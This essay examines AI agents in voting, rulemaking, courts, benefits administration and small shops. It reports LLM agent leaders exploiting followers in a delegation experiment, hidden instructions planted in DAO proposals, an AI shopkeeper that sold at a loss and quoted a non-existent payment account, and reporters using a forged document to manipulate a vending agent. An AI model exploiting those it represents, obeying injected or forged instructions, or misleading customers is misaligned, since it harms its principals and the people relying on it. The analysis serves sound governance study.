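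The agent has a lot of influence before any ranking begins. Low and Duys observe that in a deliberation on banning social media for under-15s, a parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The ranking always produces a winning statement, so the winner may simply be the blandest one on offer.

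Low and Duys designed the revision step as an afterthought but came to think it mattered most. People rarely return to correct an agent if nothing depends on the outcome. The platform tried emailing participants the position the agent predicted they were most likely to disagree with. This makes sensible use of participants' limited attention, but it cannot catch a misunderstanding that the agent does not detect.

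### How often an agent gets its principal right

An agent that represents someone should vote as that person would have, and the best-known measurements of how well agents match people come from surveys. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an agent from each transcript. The agents matched about 69% of the participants' answers to a long-running social survey. When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. The study's often-cited 85% accuracy is the first figure divided by the second.

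Models have improved greatly since then, but a survey is an easier test than a vote on a contested resolution that someone has drafted to win. Suppose that 1,000 members would split 520 to 480 in favour of a proposal, and that each agent has a 70% chance of voting as its principal would. If the errors are independent, the expected tally is 508 to 492, and there is about a 30% chance that the proposal fails to get a majority. With a split of 600 to 400, that chance falls below 1%. Agents with this error rate could therefore decide lopsided questions quite reliably, but members would still need to vote on close ones themselves.

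### Agents that choose their own leaders

The power to revoke a mandate protects principals only if the delegate minds losing those principals. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) tested this in a game in which AI agents could delegate authority to one another. Each simulation had 30 agents running on GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. An agent on its own lost 1 per round. Agents could instead form a constituency and split that loss equally, but every member except the leader lost another 0.6 for giving up control. Followers therefore did better than agents on their own only in groups of three or more, since they lost about 0.93 per round in a group of three and 1.1 in a group of two.

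The leader could exploit any follower, taking 0.4 from it each round. Groups stayed together for five rounds. Exploited followers then had to leave, while the other agents could stay, switch groups or volunteer to lead.

The threat of leaving should deter a leader who would lose more from a follower's departure than it gains by exploiting that follower. The following estimates assume that the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round and that nobody replaces a follower who leaves. A leader gains about 1.96 by exploiting one follower for five rounds. Losing that follower raises the leader's own share of the cost from then on, for an expected loss of 2.26 in a group of seven but only 1.70 in a group of eight. The leader therefore does better by exploiting in a group of eight. Accountable groups should have three to seven members, so 30 agents would need at least five groups.

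The agents pooled their authority, but their groups were unstable and leaders often exploited their followers. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations of 20 five-round periods each. In 117 of the 200 periods, at least two groups of the predicted size existed at once. Some groups grew to 14 members before they broke up. In the five simulations that began with one leader over everyone, leaders exploited their followers 52.9% of the time after the first period, and followers as a whole ended up worse off than if they had stayed alone. In the five that began without a leader, the rate was 42.2%, and followers kept about 8% of the gains from cooperation.

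The certainty that followers would leave only weakly deterred leaders, because leaders could replace them. Given the same situations, GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model, chose to exploit additional followers in 41.8% of 1,988 decisions, compared with 31.8% for Luna. Sol also mentioned more often in its written explanations that lost members would soon be replaced.

These agents played for their own points and represented no human, so the exploitation rates are weak evidence of how a DAO's voting bot would behave. The effect of scale is more likely to apply to DAOs, because a delegate representing 5,000 token holders with equal holdings loses only 0.02% of its voting weight when one of them revokes their delegation.

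### A thousand votes from one model

Separate agents can make the same mistake if they run on the same model. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with a simple formula. If each of *n* votes varies equally around its expected value and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is

(variance of one vote / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For independent votes the second factor is 1. The correlated votes therefore carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, namely

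*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, this gives 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. Adding a million more such agents leaves it at about 10, because the result cannot exceed 1/*r*. But if half of the original 1,000 agents moved to a second model whose votes were uncorrelated with the first model's, the result would rise to almost 20.

The loss matters most when the group is answering a factual question, such as whether a contractor can deliver. If each of 1,000 independent voters has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is almost certain to be right. If their votes instead have a correlation of 0.1, the majority is right only about three times in four.

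Agents may vote the same way because their principals agree, and in that case no information is lost. If 1,000 tenants all oppose a rent rise, their agents should all vote against it, and each vote should count in full. Correlation does harm when it is between the agents' errors, meaning the cases where they depart from what their principals want or from the facts. To measure that correlation, an institution would have to compare the votes with the principals' own answers.

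The constituency experiment shows how misleading raw agreement can be. Luna and Sol agreed in 96% of 4,551 decisions on whether to volunteer as leader, but both nearly always volunteered, so chance alone would have produced about the same figure. On exploitation they agreed in 66% of cases, compared with 53% expected by chance, a correlation of about 0.28. If voting errors were this correlated, no number of agents could count as more than four independent ones. However, some of the correlation surely reflects sensible reactions to the same situation, and the experiment did not measure how strongly two copies of the same model agree.

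Human votes are also highly correlated when many fund managers follow the same proxy adviser. Daly objects that an oligopoly of advisers influences voting across much of the investment industry. JPMorgan's departure could make shareholder votes more diverse. EIN Presswire's *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* predicts that AI will let investors tailor policies to each fund, so funds at the same firm will vote differently more often. But if most managers build their tools on the same two or three models, the concentration moves from the advisers to the model suppliers, where it is harder to see. According to NDTV Profit's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI For Proxy Votes*, Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC under President Biden, repeatedly warned of this kind of dependence in finance.

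### Turnout, manipulation and debate

The strongest argument for AI voting is that many people do not vote. In the United States, individual investors cast about 30% of their votes, compared with about 77% for institutions, according to *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026). Someone with 40 shares has little reason to spend an evening reading a long proxy statement. An agent can read hundreds of them at little cost and apply the shareholder's stated priorities to each, so it could make votes better informed as well as raise turnout.

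Higher turnout does not necessarily mean better representation. The SEC's staff have cleared a simpler form of automation than AI agents, in which individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board. In 2025, about a third of the votes cast at Goldman Sachs opposed $80 million in retention bonuses, while the holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote. For every 100 shares, that makes roughly 50 votes in favour, 25 against and 25 missing. If the holders of the missing shares had all given that instruction, opposition would have fallen from 33% to 25% of votes cast without anyone changing their mind.

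Hunter reports that the investor James McRitchie would prefer standing instructions based on shareholders' own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on executive pay. An AI agent could apply such instructions far better than a fixed rule can. Guidance from October 2026 lets programmes follow a third party's recommendations, with caveats, but does not require companies to offer any alternative to the board's. The default may therefore matter more than how intelligent the agent is. An agent that doesn't know what its principal wants should abstain, even though this lowers turnout.

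Anyone who wants to win a vote has a reason to influence what the agents read. EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Review* already advises companies to consider how AI will interpret their disclosures. In a DAO the risk is more direct because a proposal's author writes part of the model's input and can hide instructions to the agent in it. Logging every input helps investigators afterwards, but to stop a bad payment, the DAO needs a waiting period before execution and someone with the power to block the payment during it. On Realms, revoking a delegation after the vote is too late to stop the payment.

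A participant can manipulate a deliberation platform by sending in several agents or by instructing one to take an extreme position. Identity checks that limit each person to one agent would stop the extra agents but not the extreme instructions. In a DAO that allots votes by token, extra agents bring no extra votes, but many owners may choose the same delegate. A cap on how many votes one delegate may cast would limit its power, but ten delegates running on the same model could each stay under the cap and still make the same error. To detect shared errors, the DAO would also have to require delegates to disclose their models and then test the delegates on the same past proposals.

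None of this restores the debate that people miss when their agents attend in their place. Low and Duys concede that much of the value of deliberation comes from people sharpening their views and learning to argue with one another. They defend their system for cases where organisers would otherwise leave people out because including them costs too much. That is a good defence for a tenants' committee that now consults nobody, but a much weaker one for a citizens' assembly, where a few dozen people spend several weekends working through an issue. They may change their minds during those weekends, and an agent that had interviewed them beforehand would have represented the opinions they arrived with.

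## What happens when AI agents draft laws, rules and official decisions?

Whoever writes a proposal chooses which options the voters or officials will see. Most drafting tools that governments use are language models that an employee prompts, and few work through several steps on their own as an agent does. The legal questions are much the same for prompted models and agents, because in both cases a person with authority adopts a text that a machine wrote.

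### The influence of a first draft

Suppose the benefits agency asks a model to draft a guideline on what "serious need" means for hardship grants. The model proposes that applicants qualify if they have less than €500 in the bank. The reviewing official finds this too strict, raises the figure to €700 and adds an exception for money set aside for a funeral. Both changes improve the text, but the official doesn't ask whether savings are the right test. An applicant with €900 in the bank and €1,400 of rent due tomorrow still gets nothing, although a test based on what people owe this month would have covered her.

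The official could have started again with that other test, but this would have required new cost estimates and new reasons, while changing a number takes a minute. The draft also comes with facts that fit it, such as figures on household savings rather than evictions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, makes a fresh start even less likely.

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) proposes that agencies supervise language models as they would junior employees. He thinks they should avoid using a model where checking its answer takes as much work as producing it. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one judgment, but to check whether it is consistent with all relevant judgments, she would have to repeat the research. Omissions raise the same difficulty, because an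 official can verify every figure in a draft guideline without learning which tests the model left out.

Asking a model for several options helps somewhat. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, think an agency may be on firmer legal ground if it picks from three standards, with the advantages and disadvantages of each set out by the model, than if it adopts a single proposal without further explanation. But the model still chooses the three, and if it offers thresholds of €400, €500 and €700, the official has three versions of the same test. Officials can avoid this by writing down which approaches they want to compare before they prompt the model.

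### From draft to legal effect

A US federal regulation usually goes through six steps:

1. Staff draft a proposed rule and a preamble that explains the reasons for it.
2. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which is part of the White House budget office, reviews the proposal if it is significant.
3. An official with authority under the statute signs the proposal, and the agency publishes it.
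4. The public comments, and staff analyse the comments and revise the text.
5. The White House office reviews the final version of a significant rule.
6. An authorised official signs the final rule and the agency publishes it. It normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

AI can do much of the work in steps 1 and 4, but a human must adopt the text in steps 3 and 6, and only the final signature makes it binding.

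Laws, orders and official decisions take effect in different ways. A parliament adopts a bill by voting on it, often after committees have examined it. A judge adopts an order by signing it, and the order can bind the parties the same day. A caseworker may be able to refuse a grant with one click, and no person may need to act at all where the law allows automated decisions. When a single person adopts a text, human review depends on that person reading it.

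### The Emirates' legislative office

A year before its wider programme for AI agents, the UAE announced that AI would write new laws and revise existing ones. The law firm Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) dates the announcement to 14 April 2025. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office within the Cabinet's General Secretariat leads the work. According to the radio station Dubai Eye, the aim is to shorten the legislative process by up to 70%.

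*The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) describes a UAE system that helps develop ideas for regulations, drafts the text and assesses its effects before and after it comes into force. Human legislators remain responsible for approving and issuing the regulations. The secretariat did not name any law the system had drafted or any error it had made, so outsiders cannot judge how much the legislators change its drafts.

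If a ten-month process shrinks to three months only because drafting is faster, reviewers lose nothing, but if consultation and debate shrink too, there is less time to notice what a draft omits. The secretariat also wants to enforce rules immediately through direct connections to government databases. That could remove the chance for an official applying an absurd clause to notice the problem and report it.

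### Rules that US departments write or select with AI

More is known about the US Department of Transportation's plan, because ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reviewed meeting notes and interviewed six employees. In December 2025 a presenter showed more than 100 staff the department's version of Google's Gemini model. One attendee recalled him saying it could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. In the demonstration, Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the regulation's actual text. Another had the impression that staff would in future "proofread this machine product".

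At a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a rule should go from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, and that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce its draft. "We want good enough," he said, according to the notes. The department had lost more than 100 attorneys since President Trump's return to office, so faster drafting would give the remaining lawyers more text to check. Ascher argues for the opposite approach, in which an agency generates only as much text as its staff can review.

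A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. The rule had not yet been published, so outsiders could not check it for errors. The plan may be less advanced than it sounds. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a federal effort, and one called it marketing.

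Other bodies use AI to choose which rules to repeal. In a leaked 2025 presentation, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting body, proposed to eliminate half of all federal regulations this way, with AI drafting the documents "for attorneys to edit". The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, reports that the housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have used a tool called SweetREX on their regulations. According to Ascher, the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations for repeal and drafts the documents. Choosing the rules shapes the result much as drafting does, because lawyers who receive a list of rules to repeal will examine those rules rather than look for better candidates.

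None of these accounts identifies an error in a rule that has taken effect. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to a news report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

### Invented quotations in two court orders

The best-documented errors are in rulings by two US federal judges. In the summer of 2025, Henry Wingate paused a Mississippi law that restricted diversity programmes in public schools and universities, and Julien Neals ruled in a securities case about a biopharmaceutical company, according to the news site MeriTalk. One of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. A law school intern in Neals's chambers had also used AI. Each judge signed his ruling,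 according to the Washington Times (2025).

Neals's opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and attributed made-up quotations to judgments and to the defendants. He withdrew it on 23 July after a lawyer's letter pointed out the errors, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Wingate also withdrew his order after litigants complained. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that, between them, the two rulings also misquoted state law and referred to people who did not appear in the case.

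Both judges then changed their procedures. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. Neals has banned clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions and orders, and has added several levels of review. Attaching the cited cases should expose invented ones, but not relevant cases the draft omits. The ban works only if people obey it, and the intern had already used AI without permission.

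According to Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025), neither ruling had gone through the chambers' usual review. The cases show that a signature doesn't prove anyone checked the text, even for errors that are easy to find by looking up a citation. They show little about how well review works when it takes place. The errors were discovered because the parties had good reason to look up the sources, but an applicant who is refused a €600 grant seldom has a lawyer to do this.

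Government lawyers have had similar trouble. Raw Story's *Todd Blanche reamed by Trump judge after using AI* (2026) reports that a federal judge rebuked the acting attorney general over a filing that cited a non-existent case. The judge thought the filing was probably AI-generated and left open the possibility of later sanctions. Court filings are not binding, but an invented case cited in one could end up in a binding ruling.

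### What the text must withstand in court

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, US courts strike down rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency must connect the evidence to its choice and consider the important aspects of the problem. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v State Farm* (1983), the Transportation Department's road safety agency had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because it expected manufacturers to choose belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court found the repeal unlawful, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. Ascher notes that models tend to follow the user's lead, so a model asked to justify a repeal could easily leave out such an alternative.

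Jones and Ünel see no general ban on AI in the Act. They think a court is unlikely to ask how an agency used AI if the published reasons are sound and answer the main objections. But a judge who already doubts those reasons may become more sceptical after learning that a model helped to write them. The agency cannot defend a weak rule with better reasons generated during the lawsuit, because *SEC v Chenery* (1943) limits courts to the grounds on which the agency acted.

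The agency must also respond to significant public comments, and a model can help sort thousands of them. Jones and Ünel point out that human contractors already do this for many agencies. But the result is hard to check. If 10,000 comments arrive and the model's summary omits the only two that raise a serious safety objection, staff who reread 500 comments at random have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the two. Ascher suggests comparing the summary with comments that staff independently consider significant, or testing the model on earlier rulemakings where the agency has already analyzed the comments itself.

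Finally, the body that holds the power must itself decide on the text. In *Morgan v United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates may sift and analyse the evidence, but the official who decides must consider it. A model can probably do much of the sifting, but an official who signs without considering the evidence or arguments does not meet this requirement. The Court made the requirement hard to enforce in a 1941 *Morgan* ruling, when it said that judges should not question officials about how they reached their decisions. Courts now make exceptions mainly where there is strong evidence of bad faith or the official record does not explain the decision.

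When courts review a statute, they can examine whether parliament followed the required procedure and respected the constitution, but they seldom require it to give reasons for its choices. Legislators therefore have to notice for themselves if an AI-drafted bill overlooks an alternative.

### What the record would have to contain

A court can apply these tests to an AI-assisted text only if the agency has kept more than the final version. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* lists questions that his organisation, Governing for Impact, put to a federal agency, including which AI product it used, what it entered, what came out and how staff checked the results. Adapted to the three tests, the record should include:

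- the prompts, because "draft reasons for repealing this rule" and "compare repeal with the alternatives" produce different texts
- the outputs, including options that officials rejected
- the model version and the documents that staff gave it
- the comments, the model's summary of them and the results of staff checks
- the changes between the machine's draft and the adopted text, with the name of the official who approved it and the material that official had read

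US guidance on keeping records covers part of this. A National Archives memo, which Government Executive (2026) dates to 21 August, states that AI use does not automatically create federal records. Material may become a record if, for example, the agency relies on it to make a decision or circulates it. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies must keep prompts used for official purposes but need not keep unused query results for "personal convenience". This exception could cause a problem if an official asks a model five times whether to repeal a rule and keeps only the answer that favours repeal. The other four answers could be important evidence that she ignored objections, but the agency might treat them as unused results.

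US courts often let agencies leave internal drafts and advice out of the record for judicial review, so a court may not see a document even if the agency kept it. Some information may never reach the agency. A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, argues that federal rules for buying commercial products are poorly suited to obtaining a model's training data or audit logs from its supplier. An agency could at least keep its own prompts and outputs without the supplier's consent.

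### When the public writes with AI

Institutions also have to read what other people's AI systems write. *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that an official at the US Transportation Department, which wanted Gemini to draft its rules, described a government-wide effort to deal with AI-generated responses to market research inquiries. Courts have a similar problem. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a crowd-sourced database of about 1,600 court documents from 35 countries with AI-generated errors.

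Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They searched 12 countries and found 84 possible cases, in 11 jurisdictions, of AI increasing the number or complexity of requests enough to strain a service. In 87% of the cases, the cause was easy-to-produce, legally sophisticated text, which people generally still submitted by hand. For example, some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages, which would take an official more than 66 hours to read at a page a minute.

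Schmitz and colleagues included a case only if there was a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement from the government or a reputable third party that AI was involved. Language models helped search for and code the cases, and a human reviewed them. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 met all three conditions. Officials said AI was involved in 58 of those cases, and only third parties said so in the other 26.

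These statements are the weakest part of the evidence. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many independent mistakes across countries and services. But officials read the same news, so their mistakes may not be independent, and an agency with a backlog may find it convenient to blame AI. Only 25 cases have figures on volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The dataset may also miss cases, because officials can spot a long, polished letter more easily than a short form that AI filled in. Schmitz and colleagues therefore make no claim about how common the problem is or how much of it AI caused.

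Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools, for example to analyse public comments. In 14 cases they made submission harder, as Japanese authorities did when they blocked consultation submissions by internet address. Some authorities dismissed consultation responses in batches, which saves time but risks discarding a new objection along with hundreds of copies.

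Fees are quick to introduce, and Australia considered bringing them back for freedom of information requests. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such barriers mostly deter poorer and otherwise vulnerable people. Suppose the benefits agency charged €20 per hardship application. A claims company that keeps 10% of each €600 grant would profit only if more than a third of its applications succeeded, so the fee would deter careless mass filing, but it would also stop a family with €12 left in the bank from applying. Exempting poor applicants would exempt almost everyone the grant is for, and many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications.

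Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity checks for the most exposed services, which would let an agency limit how often each person applies without charging a fee. Applicants without a digital identity would need another way to apply. Limiting the number of applications would not shorten a 4,000-page letter, but a page limit would, and the author could use the tools that produced the letter to help cut it.

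## What happens when automated systems distribute benefits, money and contracts?

The best evidence comes from older software that helped decide who had to repay a benefit, who had committed fraud and how many hours of care a disabled person received. No court or public inquiry is known to have examined an AI agent that distributes public money, and there are no reports yet that Albania's Diella has awarded a contract.

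Most of the software in these cases applied a fixed rule or calculated a score, and none of it pursued a goal over several steps. People still often retell the cases as stories about AI. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, for example, blame the Dutch childcare benefits scandal on "a self-learning system" and treat it as a preview of government by AI agents. Much of the harm came from rules that the institutions had chosen, so smarter software would not necessarily have prevented it.

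### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match, it asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient didn't reply, or confirmed the annual figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period that figure covered.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, a total of A$13,000. She then lost her job and received benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Dividing A$13,000 by 26 gives A$500 for every fortnight, so she appeared to have failed to report A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. The department would demand part of her benefits back and could add a 10% penalty.

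The law bases these benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so an average alone cannot prove a debt. The government unlawfully raised at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the latest compensation. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

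In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging might conflict with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, but from September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week. Within months, the press was reporting many debts that were obviously wrong.

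The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017. Officials first gave him only new legal advice that supported averaging. When he asked for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 warning and falsely said that the plan had changed since then. His report concluded that the debts the system raised were accurate given the available information, and ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

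Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled several times that averaging a person's income could not prove a debt. Each time, the department corrected the debt of the person who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these first-level rulings, which made them easier to ignore. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-level rulings in future and giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

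The government ended the scheme in November 2019, more than four years after it began. By then, its most senior legal adviser had rejected averaging and a test case was about to reach court. The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million under a first settlement. Documents from the royal commission then suggested that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility, which led to a new settlement that provides A$475 million in compensation. People who had repaid an unlawful debt can generally take a fixed A$1,750 or apply for an individual assessment, which may bring up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments for individual assessments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

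The New Daily (2026) puts the government's cost at more than A$2.4 billion, for a measure meant to save A$1.7 billion. The cost roughly equals the cancelled debts plus both settlements, so most of it is money the government never had a right to.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). One misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions from its investigation cannot be used as evidence in a criminal court.

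### The Dutch childcare benefits: all or nothing

Dutch parents can receive an allowance for childcare and must pay part of the cost themselves. Under the tax administration's "all or nothing" approach, a small mistake could cost them the whole allowance. A family that had received €12,000 but paid €200 too little of its own share might have to repay all €12,000. The administration also acted against whole groups of parents at once, accepting that some of them had done nothing wrong. If it decided that parents had acted with malice or gross negligence, they could not repay in instalments.

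Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that scored applications for risk, with non-Dutch nationality as one factor, and passed the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh are therefore right that such a system existed, but it only selected applications, while officials stopped the payments and demanded the money back. Parliament's first inquiry could not determine how much the scoring added to the harm, because its terms of reference excluded risk profiles.

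That inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), found a breach of basic principles of the rule of law. The legislation had no hardship clause, and the administration treated the allowance as a mass process with little regard for individual circumstances. The inquiry also blamed the administrative courts, which for years applied the law more harshly than its text required. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reported that parents lost the allowance without being told why.

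Officials at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who did not know the rules. The National Ombudsman published a critical report in 2017, but the government saw the case as isolated. The highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law only in October 2019, about seven years after the administration began to treat parents' mistakes as fraud. The Dutch House of Representatives (2024) later held a second inquiry because the first had established what happened but not how it could have happened.

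By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the authorities had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each victim is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. In answers published by the senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026), the government says it had paid more than €1.7 billion by then. Some parents are claiming further damages.

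A quick first check missed about 14,740 of the recognised victims, or one in three. The authorities identified them only in a fuller assessment, when caseworkers had more time and information and listened to the parents' accounts.

### Michigan: silence as proof of fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which compared what claimants and employers had reported. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. It could record fraud if the claimant did not answer within ten days or ticked the wrong option. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when they found work. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 owed $5,000 before interest.

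Fraud requires intent, which an unanswered questionnaire does not prove. Claimants argued that the state had also denied them due process by seizing their wages and tax refunds without proper notice or a chance to respond. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could sue the state for damages under Michigan's constitution.

The agency later reviewed its own decisions, and Robert Charette reported the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018). The software had decided 40,195 cases alone, and 85% of its fraud findings were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 cases, of which 44% were wrong. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, though they may have handled different kinds of cases, and even 44% is too high for an agency accusing people of fraud.

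Claimants and their lawyers exposed the problem, and some of them sued in 2015. The agency had been making fully automated fraud findings for about two years when it stopped that year. It refunded about $21 million, and the state later agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### Arkansas and Idaho: care hours without an explanation

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas assessed disabled people and used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care each needed. The state then kept the nurses' assessments but used a program to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh report sudden cuts of 20% to 50% in Arkansas and Idaho, including for people with cerebral palsy and quadriplegia.

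In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order against the state because the public notice of the rule had not properly explained that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion. The lawsuits also revealed mistakes in the program. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018) that it coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which produced incorrect hours of care for hundreds of people. Recipients and a legal aid lawyer had discovered the problems by comparing individual cases. A court struck down the rule in May 2018, after more than two years, and the state adopted a different assessment.

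Idaho used a formula to set yearly budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell in 2011, recipients asked why, and the state answered that the formula was a trade secret. They sued, and a court ordered the state to disclose it. Jay Stanley (2017) of the American Civil Liberties Union, which brought the case, wrote in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted in Idaho ACLU Case* that the state had discarded about two thirds of the records it meant to use for the formula, because they were unreliable. In *K.W. v Armstrong* (2016), a federal court found that the budgets violated due process. About five years after the cuts, the state agreed to develop a new method.

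| Case | Rule or score | People affected | Who noticed | Time until it stopped | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Annual income averaged over fortnights | About 433,000 | Government lawyers, before launch | Over 4 years | Refunds and two settlements |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Full repayment after small mistakes | 43,753 recognised | Ministry officials | About 7 years | At least €30,000 each |
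| MiDAS | Mismatch or no reply treated as fraud | About 44,000 wrong findings | Claimants and lawyers | About 2 years | Refunds and a $20 million settlement |
| Arkansas | Fixed care hours for each group | Hundreds by one coding error alone | Recipients and a legal aid lawyer | Over 2 years | New assessment |
| Idaho | Budget formula | About 4,000 | Recipients and lawyers | About 5 years | New method promised |

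### Why the errors lasted

The mistakes were in the software or in an instruction to the whole office, so they affected everyone in the same position. A similar case decided correctly might have made staff suspicious, but they seldom saw one.

Most of these systems also shifted the burden of proof. Australian officials used to ask employers for details before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. In Robodebt's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people got in touch. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 76% of those who had been through the online system. Most of them had moved house, missed the letter or confirmed a correct annual figure, and had not been proved wrong about anything.

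Warnings from inside the administration are well documented in Australia and the Netherlands. In Michigan, Arkansas and Idaho, the people affected and their lawyers did most to expose the failures. The officials who ignored the warnings had a budget reason to do so, since every wrongful debt looked like a saving until someone overturned it. Wrongful refusals also make a benefits system's accounts look healthier, so they are harder to spot there than overpayments, which appear as losses.

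An AI agent could avoid some of these failures. The hardship-grant agent could write to the employer, notice that the payslips cover only half the year and ask the applicant whether she lost her job. But it could also treat an unanswered message as proof that she is hiding something, and write a much better-worded refusal than Robodebt did. The agency would have to decide how the agent should treat unanswered messages before putting it to use.

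### Shops run by AI agents

Most of what is publicly known about AI agents with their own budgets comes from small shops. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs let one of Anthropic's Claude models run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the goods, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people stocked the fridge. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent's funds fell from $1,000 to below $800. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave a discount to almost anyone who argued for one and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also failed to accept a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks worth $15.

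Anthropic then used newer models, gave the agent better records of its costs and customers, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. By December 2025 the business had expanded to New York and London and rarely had a losing week. Anthropic gave much of the credit to these procedures. It had also appointed a second agent, running on the same kind of model, to manage the shopkeeper. The manager approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused.

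The Wall Street Journal's trial went worse, and the business lost hundreds of dollars, as Joanna Stern (2025) reported in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*. The newspaper's reporters persuaded an agent to give away most of its stock, and they used a forged document to convince it that the company's board had suspended the managing agent. The agent also bought a games console for "marketing".

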